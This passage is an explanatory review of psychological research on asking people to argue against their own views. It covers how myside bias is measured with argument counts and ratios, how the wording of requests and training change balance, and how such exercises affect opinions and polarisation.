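# Asking people to argue against their own position: what it does to their arguments, their opinions and polarisation

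## What the exercise is and what it could change

People who argue against their own position give reasons, in writing or speech, why their opinion on a disputed question may be wrong. Teachers and psychologists use this exercise to make people think about the other side. Psychologists also use it to measure how one-sided people's reasoning is, and to find out whether producing the other side's arguments changes what people think or how they feel about those who disagree with them.

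The exercise's potential to change people has drawn interest because the obvious alternative, a conversation with an opponent, is hard to arrange. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) point out that Americans increasingly avoid political discussion, partly because they fear the discomfort of disagreeing and partly because they think worse of the other party's supporters than the facts warrant. If people can make the other side's case themselves, disagreement may soften without anyone having to meet an opponent. Researchers differ in what they ask people to do and in what they count as softening, and the result depends on both.

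### An example

Dana, an invented example, favours a ban on phones at her daughter's school. She rates her view at 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly against the ban) to 7 (strongly for it). A researcher then asks her to write down the reasons that bear on the question. Four of her five reasons support the ban: phones distract pupils in lessons, group chats carry bullying into the school day, children talk to each other more at lunch without phones, and teachers would no longer have to argue about phones with one pupil at a time. The fifth is against it, because a parent may need to reach a child in an emergency.

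The researcher now asks Dana whether she can think of any more reasons against the ban. She adds that some pupils rely on a phone to translate or to monitor their diabetes, and that somebody will have to collect, store and hand back several hundred phones a day. Finally, the researcher shows her the scale again. She may answer 6 as before, or 5, or even 7.

Dana's four reasons for the ban are myside arguments, meaning they support her own position. Her three reasons against it are otherside arguments. The point about emergencies is an otherside argument for Dana but a myside argument for a neighbour who opposes the ban, so researchers have to record each person's position before they can sort the arguments. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, a study of how people read about genetically modified food, readers first rated their agreement that such food is safe on a six-point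 scale. The researchers treated answers of 1 to 3 as disagreement and 4 to 6 as agreement, and sorted all later information accordingly. Because the scale has no midpoint, even readers who leaned only slightly one way were counted as agreeing or disagreeing.

Myside bias is the tendency to produce, seek or judge reasons in favour of one's own position. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report that people in their own research tended to give more arguments for their position than against it. Dana's first list, with four reasons on her side and one on the other, fits this pattern. But a list shows only the reasons a person produces. Someone who writes a balanced one may still read only articles by supporters of the ban, or rate good evidence lower because it comes from opponents.

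### Two versions of the exercise

Dana wrote reasons on both sides. In the other main version of the exercise, the researcher would have told her to put her opinion aside and argue only against the ban, as well as she could. Psychologists call this counter-attitudinal advocacy, which means arguing on request for a position one does not hold.

Listing reasons on both sides and arguing only for the opposing side differ in more than strength, so it is unsafe to apply results from one to the other. When Dana lists reasons on both sides, the balance between them is informative because she chose it. When she is told to write only against the ban, the researcher has chosen the balance, and the absence of myside arguments shows that she followed instructions. With both lists in front of her, she can compare them and may decide that her original four reasons still look better. If she argues only against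 the ban, she builds a single case without rehearsing her own, and may persuade herself of some of it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) found this kind of effect even among experienced debaters who were randomly assigned a side.

People can also fail at the two tasks in different ways. Someone asked to list both sides can give only one token objection, while someone asked to argue only for the side they reject may not do it. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 17.3% of the people told to argue against their own view did not do so.

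*The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, by Wolfe and Britt, shows that the side a person argues for does not by itself determine how much opposing material they use. Wolfe and Britt had 86 participants write essays either for or against the side they preferred. They told some participants to do balanced research and let others research without restrictions. Participants told to do balanced research included significantly more information from the other side in their essays. Instructions can therefore influence whether people address the opposing case, both when they argue for their own view and when they argue against it.

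Small additions to the task can change its effect. *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker on attitudes to universal health care. In their first experiment, all 484 participants wrote an argument that a supposed discussion partner with the opposite view might give. Half of them also had to picture the partner's life, intentions and interests. Those participants were less receptive to the opposing view and changed their attitudes less, and a second sample of 998 people showed the same result. Catapano's explanation is that they imagined the partner rather well and wrote arguments that appealed to the partner's values instead of their own. She was encouraged that writing the argument without imagining the partner seemed to make people more receptive. However,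 the experiments used writing alone as the baseline, so they are better evidence about the extra instruction than about the writing itself.

### Four things that could change

A researcher could measure the exercise's effect on the balance of Dana's arguments, their quality, her opinion and her confidence in it, or her feelings towards people who oppose the ban.

Balance is the easiest to measure because it only takes counting. Before the extra request, four of Dana's five reasons supported her own side; afterwards, four of seven did. The count would have been the same if her two new reasons had been weak ones, such as that pupils like their phones and that phones are expensive.

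Measuring the quality of reasons requires someone to judge them. In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) ran twelve experiments on ways of improving everyday reasoning, in which students reasoned about current social and political issues and were scored on the quality of their arguments. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) had opponents judge the arguments. An Ideological Turing Test checks whether someone can state an opposing view well enough to pass for a person who holds it. In their version, vegans and non-vegans, supporters and opponents of Covid-19 vaccines, and Leave and Remain voters in the Brexit referendum each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might. An argument passed if people who actually held the view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own camp. Because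 everyone wrote the same number of reasons for each side, the lists could vary in quality but not in balance.

The 1-to-7 scale measures Dana's opinion. Her confidence needs a separate question, because she could answer 6 both times and be much less sure the second time. An unchanged opinion also doesn't mean that she ignored the new reasons. She may accept that storing hundreds of phones is a real problem and still think the ban is worth the trouble.

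Researchers often measure feelings with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group or person from 0 to 100. Dana could keep her opinion but stop thinking of the ban's opponents as careless parents, or concede several of their points without liking them any better. Brand and colleagues found that people who passed their test were less likely to rate opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who think well of their opponents probably listen to them more and so learn their arguments.

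### Three senses of polarisation

Much of the interest in the exercise comes from the hope that it reduces polarisation, a word with several meanings.

Attitude polarisation means that one person's opinion becomes more extreme or more confident in the direction it already had. Dana polarises in this sense if she goes from 6 to 7. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* (Smith, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar idea "individual polarization". How researchers measure it matters a lot. In a well-known experiment by Lord and colleagues, recounted in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, supporters and opponents of capital punishment evaluated two studies with opposing results. Both camps then said they had become more extreme, but Lord and colleagues did not measure their attitudes again. Later researchers who did found no such movement, and if anything a slight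 shift towards the middle. Researchers therefore need to have Dana rate her opinion on the scale before and after the exercise, not just ask her whether it has made her surer of the ban.

Opinion polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on an issue. Suppose supporters of the ban average 6 and opponents average 2, a distance of 4. If each group moves one point towards the other, the distance halves. If both groups move up one point, to 7 and 3, the supporters have become more extreme but the distance is still 4. In *Unraveling polarization*, Kish Bar-On, Dimant and colleagues (2024) argue for distinguishing the individual level from the collective level in this way, and consider it an open question whether adding up individuals' survey answers captures how divided a society is. The experiments use the term more loosely. Zhu and colleagues, for example, treat a participant's movement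 towards the opposite side as a fall in opinion polarisation.

Iyengar and Wagner, in *Conceptualizing affective polarization*, give the dominant definition of affective polarisation as the gap between positive feelings towards one's own party and negative feelings towards other parties. A school phone ban is not tied to a party, but *Affective polarization around issues* (2025) describes how the same hostility can form between people who share only an opinion and people who disagree with them. Measuring the gap takes two ratings. If Dana gives fellow supporters of the ban 80 degrees of warmth and opponents 35, the gap is 45. It shrinks to 30 if she warms to opponents and gives them 50, but also if she cools towards her own side and gives it 65, even though she then feels no warmer towards opponents. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based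 affective animosity*, asked only about warmth towards an opponent, so their results concern one half of the gap.

Some people doubt that less polarisation is always better. Smith and colleagues argue that polarisation plays an important role in political engagement, and that the discussion among like-minded people that makes groups more extreme has also produced mass movements against inequality and dictatorship. Their argument applies mainly to opinions, and gives less reason to value dislike of opponents for its own sake.

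### How experiments tell these changes apart

If Dana goes from 6 to 5, the exercise may have had nothing to do with it. Perhaps she guessed what the researcher wanted, or just ticked a different box. Experiments deal with this by assigning people to tasks at random, so that the groups are alike on average before they begin. A control group does something else, or nothing, and its answers show how far people would have moved anyway.

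In their experiment, Gamba and colleagues randomly assigned each of 203 students to argue for their own side or the opposite side of an issue such as abortion law. Students who wrote for their own side served as the control group. The researchers did not randomize whether students wrote alone or debated a partner. The debates took place in autumn 2023 and spring 2024, and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, shortly after a US presidential election. Comparisons between sides are therefore more reliable than comparisons between writing and debating.

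To say how large a difference is, researchers often report a standardised effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If people who did the exercise average 4.7 on the phone-ban scale, the control group averages 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, or d = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.2 the groups overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the control group scores above the exercise group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zhu and colleagues also report a related measure, d<sub>z</sub>, for changes in the same people over time. It is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so it is not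 interchangeable with d.

With these tools, researchers can see that the outcomes do not always change together. In the study by Gamba and colleagues, students who wrote for the opposite side moved 0.91 points towards it on a five-point scale, and 0.73 points of that shift remained about two weeks later. Around 60% also felt warmer towards an opponent right after writing, but only 38% did at the follow-up, when the average change was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only 50 students were in the writing groups, so these figures are rough. The students whose argument the judges picked as better showed no reliable sign of changing their opinions or feelings more than the others did.

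Zhu and colleagues had most of their 527 US adults argue either for or against their own view with a chatbot that took the other side. Right afterwards, people who had argued for their own view, and so heard the opposing case from the chatbot, had softened more in both their feelings (d = 0.21) and their opinions (d = 0.20). The researchers estimate that changed opinions could account for only 15% of the difference in feelings. The result casts some doubt on the idea that people can make the opposing case themselves instead of hearing it from someone else. But those who argued against their own view also heard a fluent chatbot defend it, which would not happen to someone writing alone, like Dana.

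## Measuring how one-sided people's arguments are to begin with

Dana gave four reasons for the phone ban and one against it before the researcher asked her for more. That first list is her baseline. Without it, the researcher couldn't tell whether asking for more made her reasons more balanced or she would have written a balanced list anyway.

David Perkins's group at Harvard developed a procedure for collecting such lists that influenced much of the later research. Perkins published the experiments in 2019, but they come from a project report dated February 1986. The baselines therefore describe American students and adults of the mid-1980s, and one of the questions they considered was about a nuclear freeze and the risk of world war.

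### Collecting the reasons

The group first looked for questions that the youngest students could follow, where people could make a substantial case for either side from common knowledge and specialist knowledge gave nobody a big advantage. It tested the questions before using them. If there is little to say for one side of a question, a short list of arguments for that side is no evidence of how one-sided the writer is.

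Students first answered the question yes or no as a "snap judgment", which established their side before they started listing reasons. They also rated their confidence in that answer and reported how interested they were in the question and how much they had already thought about it.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts on blank pages, so that nobody would run out of space. They were asked to include every point they thought of, even points that might not count in the end. Otherwise, a careful person might think of an objection, reject it and leave it out, and a judge would assume she had never thought of it.

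The instructions never used the word "argument", because the group worried that students would think of a quarrel and defend their answer instead of exploring the question. In one experiment the interviewer also told students that the aim was to show what it is to think well about the issue, not to persuade anyone. These precautions make it less likely that one-sided lists came from misunderstanding the task, though a student who has just committed to "yes" may still feel that she ought to justify it.

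Lack of time doesn't seem to explain short lists. In the same experiment, students had fifteen minutes but used just under ten on average, and only one of the 20 wanted longer. Having to write doesn't seem to explain them either. Perkins had 30 high school and college students give reasons aloud on one question and in writing on another. They tended to produce more sentences when they spoke, but not reliably more reasons on either side.

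Perkins also taped interviews in which people talked through controversial issues (Finocchiaro, 1994, *Two Empirical Approaches to the Study of Reasoning*). Perkins concluded that the most common flaw in reasoning is neglecting the case for the other side. Finocchiaro independently reached the same conclusion by studying the arguments in Galileo's *Two Chief World Systems*.

### Turning a list into a number

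Two judges scored the lists independently. When students had written lists both before and after a course, the group shuffled them together so that the judges could not tell which were which. Both judges scored a random part of the material so that the group could check how well they agreed. Their counts correlated at 0.93 for otherside arguments and 0.70 for myside arguments, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Counts can correlate highly even if one judge always counts a little more generously, so the group adjusted the scores to remove such differences. It also dropped measures on which the judges agreed poorly.

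If m is the number of myside arguments and o the number of otherside arguments, then:

myside ratio = m ÷ (m + o)

Dana's first list has a ratio of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A ratio of 0.5 means balance, and 1 means that every reason supports the person's own side. Some researchers instead report the difference, m − o, which is 3 for Dana's list and 0 for a balanced one.

The two measures can rank people differently. Suppose Dana's neighbour gives two reasons against the ban and none for it:

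| | Myside | Otherside | m ÷ (m + o) | m − o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Neighbour | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |

The neighbour is more one-sided by the ratio, but Dana is more one-sided by the difference, because the difference also depends on how much people write. If n is the total number of reasons and r is the ratio, then m − o = n(2r − 1). Someone who wrote twice as much as Dana in the same proportions, with eight reasons for her side and two against, would still have a ratio of 0.8 but a difference of 6. The ratio is therefore the better measure of balance. However, it gives a list of one reason the same weight as a list of twelve, and it is undefined for someone who writes nothing.

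Averaging people's ratios can give a different result from pooling their arguments. If one person gives one myside argument and nothing else, and another gives six arguments on each side, their ratios are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Pooling their arguments gives 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54. Both figures are correct, but the average gives the first person's single argument as much weight as the other person's twelve. This probably explains why some of the ratios Perkins reports are higher than the average counts beside them would suggest.

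### What people write when nobody asks for the other side

In the experiment with one-to-one interviews, the 20 high school students first gave an average of 3.45 myside arguments and 0.73 otherside arguments, so about 83% of their arguments were myside. They also developed their own side more, adding an average of 4.6 elaborations, or supporting points, to their myside arguments and only 0.28 to their otherside arguments.

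Other groups that Perkins tested before a course of instruction were similarly one-sided:

| Group | Myside | Otherside | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 high school debate students | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 35 first-year liberal arts students | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 27 graduate students in education | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 41 first-year law students | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 37 high school students about to take a reasoning course | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

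The law students gave the most reasons for their own side, but no more for the other side than the liberal arts students did. People who are good at producing reasons evidently don't necessarily produce a balanced list. Perkins found a similar pattern among college students with high intelligence scores.

Schooling made little difference. In earlier research, Perkins had compared first-year and fourth-year students in high school, college and graduate school, and found that they gained about a tenth of an argument per year of education. Some of that gain may come from weaker students dropping out, because the research compared different students rather than following the same ones over time. People who had left education several years earlier reasoned much like students with similar schooling, so they had apparently not learned to consider the other side from life experience either.

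In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked 112 undergraduates for reasons for and against their own position on three issues. The students gave more reasons for their position than against it on all three, but the imbalance was smaller among those in later years of university. This doesn't directly contradict Perkins, whose figure of a tenth of an argument concerns how much students write, not how they divide it between the two sides. Toplak and Stanovich also explicitly asked for both sides, so university may make students better at answering that request without making them more likely to consider the other side when nobody asks.

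A person's baseline on one question is also only a rough guide to how they will reason about another. When Perkins had 64 people consider two social issues, the number of myside arguments they gave on one correlated at only about 0.36 with the number they gave on the other, and the correlation was similar for otherside arguments. A single-question baseline is good enough for comparing groups, but it would be a mistake to label Dana a one-sided thinker because of one list about phones.

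### Decisions that people care about

In his Experiment 12, Perkins tested whether people give thin, one-sided lists because they don't care much about nuclear weapons policy or school funding. He used posters to recruit 39 adults who were in the middle of a major decision about work, health, education, family or something similar. They were aged 19 to 57 and had an average of 16 years of education. Each received a questionnaire by post and wrote about both their own decision and the nuclear freeze, with the order varied between participants.

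| | Personal decision | Nuclear freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Myside arguments | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Otherside arguments | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Myside ratio | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Hours of earlier thought | 125 | 10.5 |

The ratio for the nuclear freeze differed reliably from balance, but the ratio for personal decisions did not. The two ratios also differed reliably from each other. These results alone don't show that people reason fairly once something important is at stake.

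Perkins himself points out that the way he recruited them rules out that conclusion. A woman who is certain that she should leave her job doesn't answer a poster for people struggling with a decision. The people who do answer are probably stuck because they can see strong reasons on both sides. The posters therefore selected for balanced lists on the personal question but not on the nuclear freeze. Many people may make important decisions one-sidedly without noticing any difficulty. A fairer comparison would recruit people facing a particular choice, such as whether to accept a job offer, however easy or hard they found it.

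The experiment gives some support for using public issues. People who gave more reasons about the nuclear freeze also tended to give more about a personal decision, with correlations of 0.38 for arguments on their own side and 0.34 for arguments on the other side. These correlations are about as high as those between two public issues. The arguments people list on public issues therefore seem to reflect something about how they reason in private life, though not very precisely.

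### A recent study of genetically modified food

*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, published in October 2026, measured one-sidedness after people had read both sides of an issue. The 57 participants, students at a Chinese polytechnic, first rated how much they agreed that genetically modified food is safe. They then read a page with two passages of almost the same length, one on the left defending the food's safety and one on the right questioning it. After some number puzzles, included to put a gap between reading and writing, they wrote as many arguments as they could for their initial position and as many as they could against it.

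The 57 students wrote 322 responses. Two researchers independently classified each response as supporting the safety claim, opposing it, or neither, and disagreed on only three. They set aside five responses that were vague, repeated or irrelevant, which left 189 myside and 128 otherside arguments. On average, students gave 1.07 more myside than otherside arguments (m − o). Eighteen students gave equal numbers for both sides, and the other 39 gave more for their own.

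Pooled, these arguments have a ratio of 0.60, well below the 0.83 of Perkins's high school students. But the Chinese students had just read the case against their position, and the researchers then asked them for it, so their ratio doesn't measure how one-sided their arguments would be without prompting. Some imbalance remained even with this help. Most of the students leaned only slightly, with 35 of the 57 choosing one of the two middle answers on the six-point scale. Their arguments were about as unbalanced as those of students with firmer views, but only three students had chosen an extreme answer, too few to say much about committed supporters or opponents.

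The students also wore eye-tracking glasses. On average they spent 36% of their viewing time on the passage that agreed with them and 29% on the other. Students with a larger gap in viewing time tended to write more one-sided lists (a correlation of 0.78). Reading one passage for longer may have made its arguments easier to remember, but the study can't establish this, because whatever made students favour one side could have affected both their reading and their writing.

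### Argument repertoire and thinking aloud

Researchers in political communication often measure a person's argument repertoire. They ask for reasons for and against an opinion, discard invalid or repeated ones, and count the rest. Participants may include reasons they think matter to other people, even if they don't find them convincing. The count therefore reflects what people know about a debate more than what they would consider without being asked.

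A person's total repertoire also doesn't measure balance. Dana's first list gives her a repertoire of 5, but she would also score 5 if she listed five reasons for the ban and none against it. Researchers studying one-sidedness have to count each side's reasons separately.

Thinking aloud captures reactions that people may leave out of a written list. Iordanou, Fotiou and colleagues (2025), in *Examining myside bias on a controversial historical event*, used this method with 30 Greek-Cypriot pupils aged 11 and 12. The pupils read two accounts of the 1974 war in Cyprus taken from school textbooks. The Greek-Cypriot historian called Turkey's military action an "invasion", while the Turkish-Cypriot historian called it a "peace operation". The pupils read one sentence at a time from cards and said what they thought and felt after each.

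The researchers transcribed the recordings and divided them into ideas. An idea was usually a single clause, but they kept clauses together if they belonged to the same thought. They sorted the ideas into categories such as explanations, evaluations, and opinions for or against each side. Two people coded the same sample, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

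In the first session, the pupils expressed 65 opinions that supported their own side or criticised the other, and 20 that did the reverse. The first group's share is 0.76, close to Perkins's ratios, but an opinion like "the Turks were wrong" is not necessarily a reason for anything, and opinions made up only about 6% of the ideas. Much of the difference between the two accounts was in the pupils' inferences. They made 91 mistaken or irrelevant ones while reading the Turkish-Cypriot account, but only 21 while reading the Greek-Cypriot one. A written list would not show this. It is unclear how much of this difference is bias, because the pupils had learned the Greek-Cypriot version at school and sometimes at home, and people make more mistakes with unfamiliar material.

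Iordanou and colleagues repeated the task with 24 of the pupils after nine debate sessions. The pupils had debated either soft drinks or illegal immigration to the United States and, at the end, Turkish settlers in Cyprus. They now made more evaluative comments about what they read, but these were still mainly critical of the other side. There was no control group, so the pupils might have commented more the second time even without the debates. Both times, they supported the other side more often when reading that side's account, but this finding is based on only 20 statements in total.

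Having people think aloud takes much more work than collecting lists. Each session lasted 20 to 25 minutes, with one researcher for every pupil. The researcher's presence may also affect what people say, especially when the subject is a war that drove some of their families from their homes.

### What can distort the count

Some questions have more good arguments on one side. If Dana supported a ban on using phones while driving, a myside ratio of 0.8 might fairly reflect the arguments available. Choosing issues carefully helps, but researchers can also compare people on opposite sides. If position had no influence and 70% of everybody's reasons favoured the school phone ban, supporters would have a myside ratio of 0.7 and opponents 0.3, giving an average of 0.5. If both groups have ratios above 0.5, the question itself can't fully explain the imbalance. In the genetically modified food study,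 supporters and opponents of the safety claim each spent more time on the passage they agreed with, so the difference in viewing time did not arise because everyone found the same passage more interesting.

The count also depends on where one reason ends and the next begins. Dana's point about bullying could be counted as three: cruel messages arrive during lessons, victims dread looking at their phones at lunch, and teachers spend the afternoon sorting out the quarrels. She would then have six myside arguments instead of four, and her ratio would rise from 0.8 to 0.86 even though she had added no new ideas. Perkins's judges tried to prevent this by counting elaborations separately, but the boundary is hard to draw. When students sorted their own points into main and supporting ones, they agreed with the judges only 62% of the time. Because students elaborate their own side much more, a judge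 who splits points into more arguments will usually make them look more biased. In the interview experiment, counting every elaboration as an argument would raise the ratio from 0.83 to 0.89.

Short answers can make people look more one-sided than they are. Dana's only reason against the ban came fifth. If she had stopped after four, her ratio would have been 1.0, and a researcher might have thought she could see nothing wrong with the ban. Anything that shortens lists, such as a small answer box or an impatient class, can have this effect. A single reason also changes the ratio much more in a short list than in a long one. One otherside argument lowers the ratio from 1.0 to 0.67 for a person with two myside arguments, but only to 0.89 for a person with eight. Researchers should report both counts along with the ratio, so that readers can see how many reasons it summarises.

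The layout of the form can even hide the imbalance. If it has a fixed number of boxes for each side, as in the Ideological Turing Test by Brand and colleagues, every completed form has a ratio of 0.5, so even a very one-sided participant looks balanced. If people can fill in as many boxes as they like under "for" and "against", they can still see that the researcher wants both, and this alone can change what they write. To find out what people consider unprompted, researchers need to give them a blank page and sort the reasons afterwards.

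## Wording the request for arguments against one's own position

The students in Perkins's baselines gave few arguments for the other side, but nobody had asked them for any. Requests for such arguments vary in strength. A weak request lets people decide how much to write against their own view, if anything. In a strong one, the researcher or teacher sets a number of arguments, or keeps asking for more after people think they have finished.

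### A plain request for both sides

In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, Toplak and Stanovich gave 112 students three positions to argue about. One was that university students should pay the full cost of their education, $12,000 a year, instead of the roughly $3,500 they were paying at the time. The instruction read "Please write down arguments both for and against this position." The researchers also told students to take their time and write as much as they could. The students therefore knew to argue against their own view too, but they still gave more arguments for it.

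A plain request evidently doesn't guarantee balance. It's unclear how much the request helped, because Toplak and Stanovich had no comparison group that wrote without it. The wording may also have allowed the imbalance, because it didn't suggest that the two sides should get similar space. Someone who tries to write as much as she can will probably write most on the side where reasons come easily.

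Choosing participants for their intelligence or open-mindedness would probably not have reduced the imbalance, which was unrelated to the students' cognitive ability. Stanovich and Toplak report that it was also unrelated to dogmatism, need for cognition (how much people enjoy thinking hard), and scores on a scale of actively open-minded thinking. Students in later years of university showed a smaller imbalance, even after the researchers allowed for age and ability.

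Perkins's Experiment 9, run in the summer of 1984, allows a before-and-after comparison of 20 high school students aged 15 to 18. Each student first wrote about either school funding or the nuclear freeze. They were told to be thorough but were not asked for the other side. On a second, different question, the experimenter asked them for as many reasons as possible, even insignificant ones, and encouraged them to give reasons on both sides. These instructions were also printed beside the answer space.

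| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Myside arguments | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Otherside arguments | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| All arguments | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Myside ratio | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The ratios in the last row come from the average counts:

before: 3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 0.8) = 0.79

after: 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2.0) = 0.56

Part of this improvement came from students writing fewer arguments for their own side. If they had still given 3.1 myside arguments, the ratio would have been 3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 2.0) = 0.61, so the extra otherside arguments account for about four-fifths of the change. The students wrote only 0.6 more arguments in total, because they wrote one fewer myside argument for every two otherside arguments they added.

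The increase in otherside arguments was statistically significant, but the fall in myside arguments was small enough to be due to chance. Perkins also notes that some of the twelve students who took the test during class may have rushed the second question, which could have affected the results.

The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of doing the task a second time. But practice probably explains little of the increase. Perkins also tested debate, liberal arts, education and law students at the start and end of their courses, without asking them for the other side. On average they gained between 0 and 0.5 otherside arguments, and none of the gains was reliable. The comparison is rough because those students waited months between the two tests, while the high school students took them one after the other.

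### Step-by-step prompts

Scaffolding means prompting a person step by step to develop an argument without supplying any of its content. Perkins used it in Experiment 8, the one-to-one interviews with 20 high school students. After each student had finished a first list of arguments, the interviewer pressed for the other side of the case and asked for a set number of further arguments. The interviewer also had students restate the question, separate their main points from supporting ones, check whether each main point was relevant, and pick out their strongest reasons.

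The prompts were the same for every issue and contained no issue-specific hints, so the students came up with all the new arguments themselves. The table shows how many they added in response to the otherside and quota prompts.

| | First list | Added after prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myside arguments | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Otherside arguments | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Myside elaborations | 4.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
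| Otherside elaborations | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Students who seemed to have run out of ideas after ten minutes went on to triple their number of arguments. By the end, 45% of the arguments went against their own position, which was not reliably different from half. But with only 20 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest remaining imbalance.

Perkins reports that otherside arguments increased by 700% and otherside elaborations by 1333%. These percentages are so large mainly because the students started close to zero. The same is true of the effect sizes, 4.4 for otherside arguments and 2.3 for myside arguments. Perkins divided each gain by the standard deviation of the first lists, and students varied less in how many otherside arguments they first listed than in how many myside arguments. The raw gain of 4.9 arguments is easier to interpret and still impressive.

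The prompts also brought out most of the objections that the students considered strongest. When the students picked their two strongest otherside arguments, an average of 1.55 came from the prompted material, compared with only 0.38 for their own side. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because the first lists contained only 0.73 otherside arguments on average and students usually needed at least one new argument to pick two. But the comparison suggests that people's first thoughts include what they see as the best reasons for their own side and leave out most of the best reasons against it.

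Students who wrote short first lists did not respond noticeably worse to the quota than those who wrote long ones. Confidence did not seem to be much of an obstacle either, since its correlation with the response to the prompts was weak and unreliable (−0.19). So a teacher has no good reason to give up on a student who starts with two reasons and is sure she is right. The student may still be sure afterwards, though, since only three of the 20 students changed sides.

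Before they saw the issue, the students had also listed advice for thinking well about an important decision. They commonly suggested considering all viewpoints and getting the facts, and five specifically recommended looking at pros and cons. Students who offered more advice gave a smaller share of otherside arguments in their first lists (a correlation of −0.44), but they tended to produce more otherside arguments once the interviewer prompted them (0.52). Perkins points out that they may not have connected advice about decisions with a question about whether a claim was true. Even so, it seems unwise to assume that people who recommend considering both sides will do it without being asked directly.

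### Does scaffolding work better than a plain request?

Perkins concludes that simply asking for more arguments is no real substitute for scaffolding. This is true of the number of arguments. After the simple request, students gave 2.5 arguments for their own side and 2.0 for the other side. With scaffolding, they ended up with 7.3 and 5.6.

However, asking once brought students about as close to balance as the long interview did. Calculated from the average counts, the myside ratio was 0.56 after the plain request and about 0.57 (7.3 ÷ 12.9) for the students scaffolded by the interview, although the plain request produced only about a third as many arguments. A teacher who only wants a more balanced list may not need the interview, which is more useful for getting students to search hard for arguments against their own position.

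The two experiments are hard to compare fairly, though. The scaffolded students kept adding to a list on the same question, so their counts could only go up, while the students who received the plain request started again on a new question, so their counts could fall. The scaffolded students also had an adult's full attention, while the others worked in classrooms, and students weren't randomly assigned to the two procedures. Because all the scaffolded students received the same package, their experiment can't show whether the quota, the prompts about the other side or the interviewer's patience made the most difference. A randomised experiment with a few hundred people could compare the wordings directly.

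### Training people to do it unasked

A request to consider the other side has to be repeated every time. In Experiments 5 to 7, Perkins tested whether a course could get students to do this without being asked. The course had 16 lessons of about an hour each over four weeks. Its teachers urged students to come up with many reasons and warned them about myside bias. In the exercises, students had to find reasons against their own position. They also learned to check whether reasons were true and relevant, and whether a set of reasons was complete.

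The 37 students came from a vocational, a parochial and a public high school. At the end of the course, they took the same kind of test as at the start, again without being asked for the other side. Their otherside arguments had risen from 1.2 to 2.3, and their myside ratio had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The pattern was nearly the same in all three schools, although the teachers had stressed different parts of the course. Two of the groups differed significantly in IQ scores but not in their gains.

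| Group | Length of course | Change in myside arguments | Change in otherside arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning course | 4 weeks | +0.4 | +1.1* |
| High school debate | 2 semesters | +1.0* | 0.0 |
| Critical liberal arts | 2 semesters | +0.6* | +0.4 |
| Education | 1 semester | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Law | 2 semesters | +0.1 | +0.3 |

\* Statistically reliable change

Sixteen lessons added about as many otherside arguments as the single request in Experiment 9, which added 1.2. The course's advantage is that students gave these arguments without being asked. But they had just spent four weeks practising objections to their own opinions, and an instructor supervised the final test in class, so many of them could probably guess what sort of answer their teachers hoped for. The test also came at the end of the course, so it doesn't show whether students still looked for objections a few months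 later.

By contrast, after two semesters in the debate class, the 33 students gave one more argument for their own side and no more for the other. This is surprising because their teachers stressed attention to both sides, and a debater might have to argue for and against a proposal in the same weekend. Learning to argue whichever side they were given apparently didn't lead them to question their own opinions when they were free to write what they liked.

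Perkins had no untrained control groups, and the students were not randomly assigned to their courses, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of people who join a debate class. Still, the students who improved had practised giving reasons against their own opinions, which is some reason to have people practise that specifically.

### Instructions for essays

An essay usually defends a position, so it can reasonably contain more myside than otherside arguments. For this reason, Wolfe and Britt call an essay one-sided only if it never mentions the other side. If Dana gave six reasons for the phone ban, then mentioned one objection and rebutted it, her essay would not count as one-sided. Their percentages of one-sided essays therefore can't be compared with myside ratios.

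In their first experiment, 86 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio considered a proposal to require every student to take two years of mathematics, including calculus. As the researchers intended, nearly all of them disliked it. They could read 16 short web pages, eight for the proposal and eight against, and take notes before writing. The researchers told one group to follow as many or as few links as they wished. The other group also received the instruction "Read enough information so that you have a balanced understanding of the issue" and a reminder to read material on both sides.

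Half of the essays by students without the balanced instruction were one-sided, compared with 27.5% of those by students who received it. But the whole difference came from students who were arguing for the view they already held:

| Side the student had to argue | One-sided essays, no balanced instruction | One-sided essays, balanced instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Against the proposal (own view) | 56% of 25 | 11% of 19 |
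| For the proposal (opposite view) | 43% of 21 | 43% of 21 |

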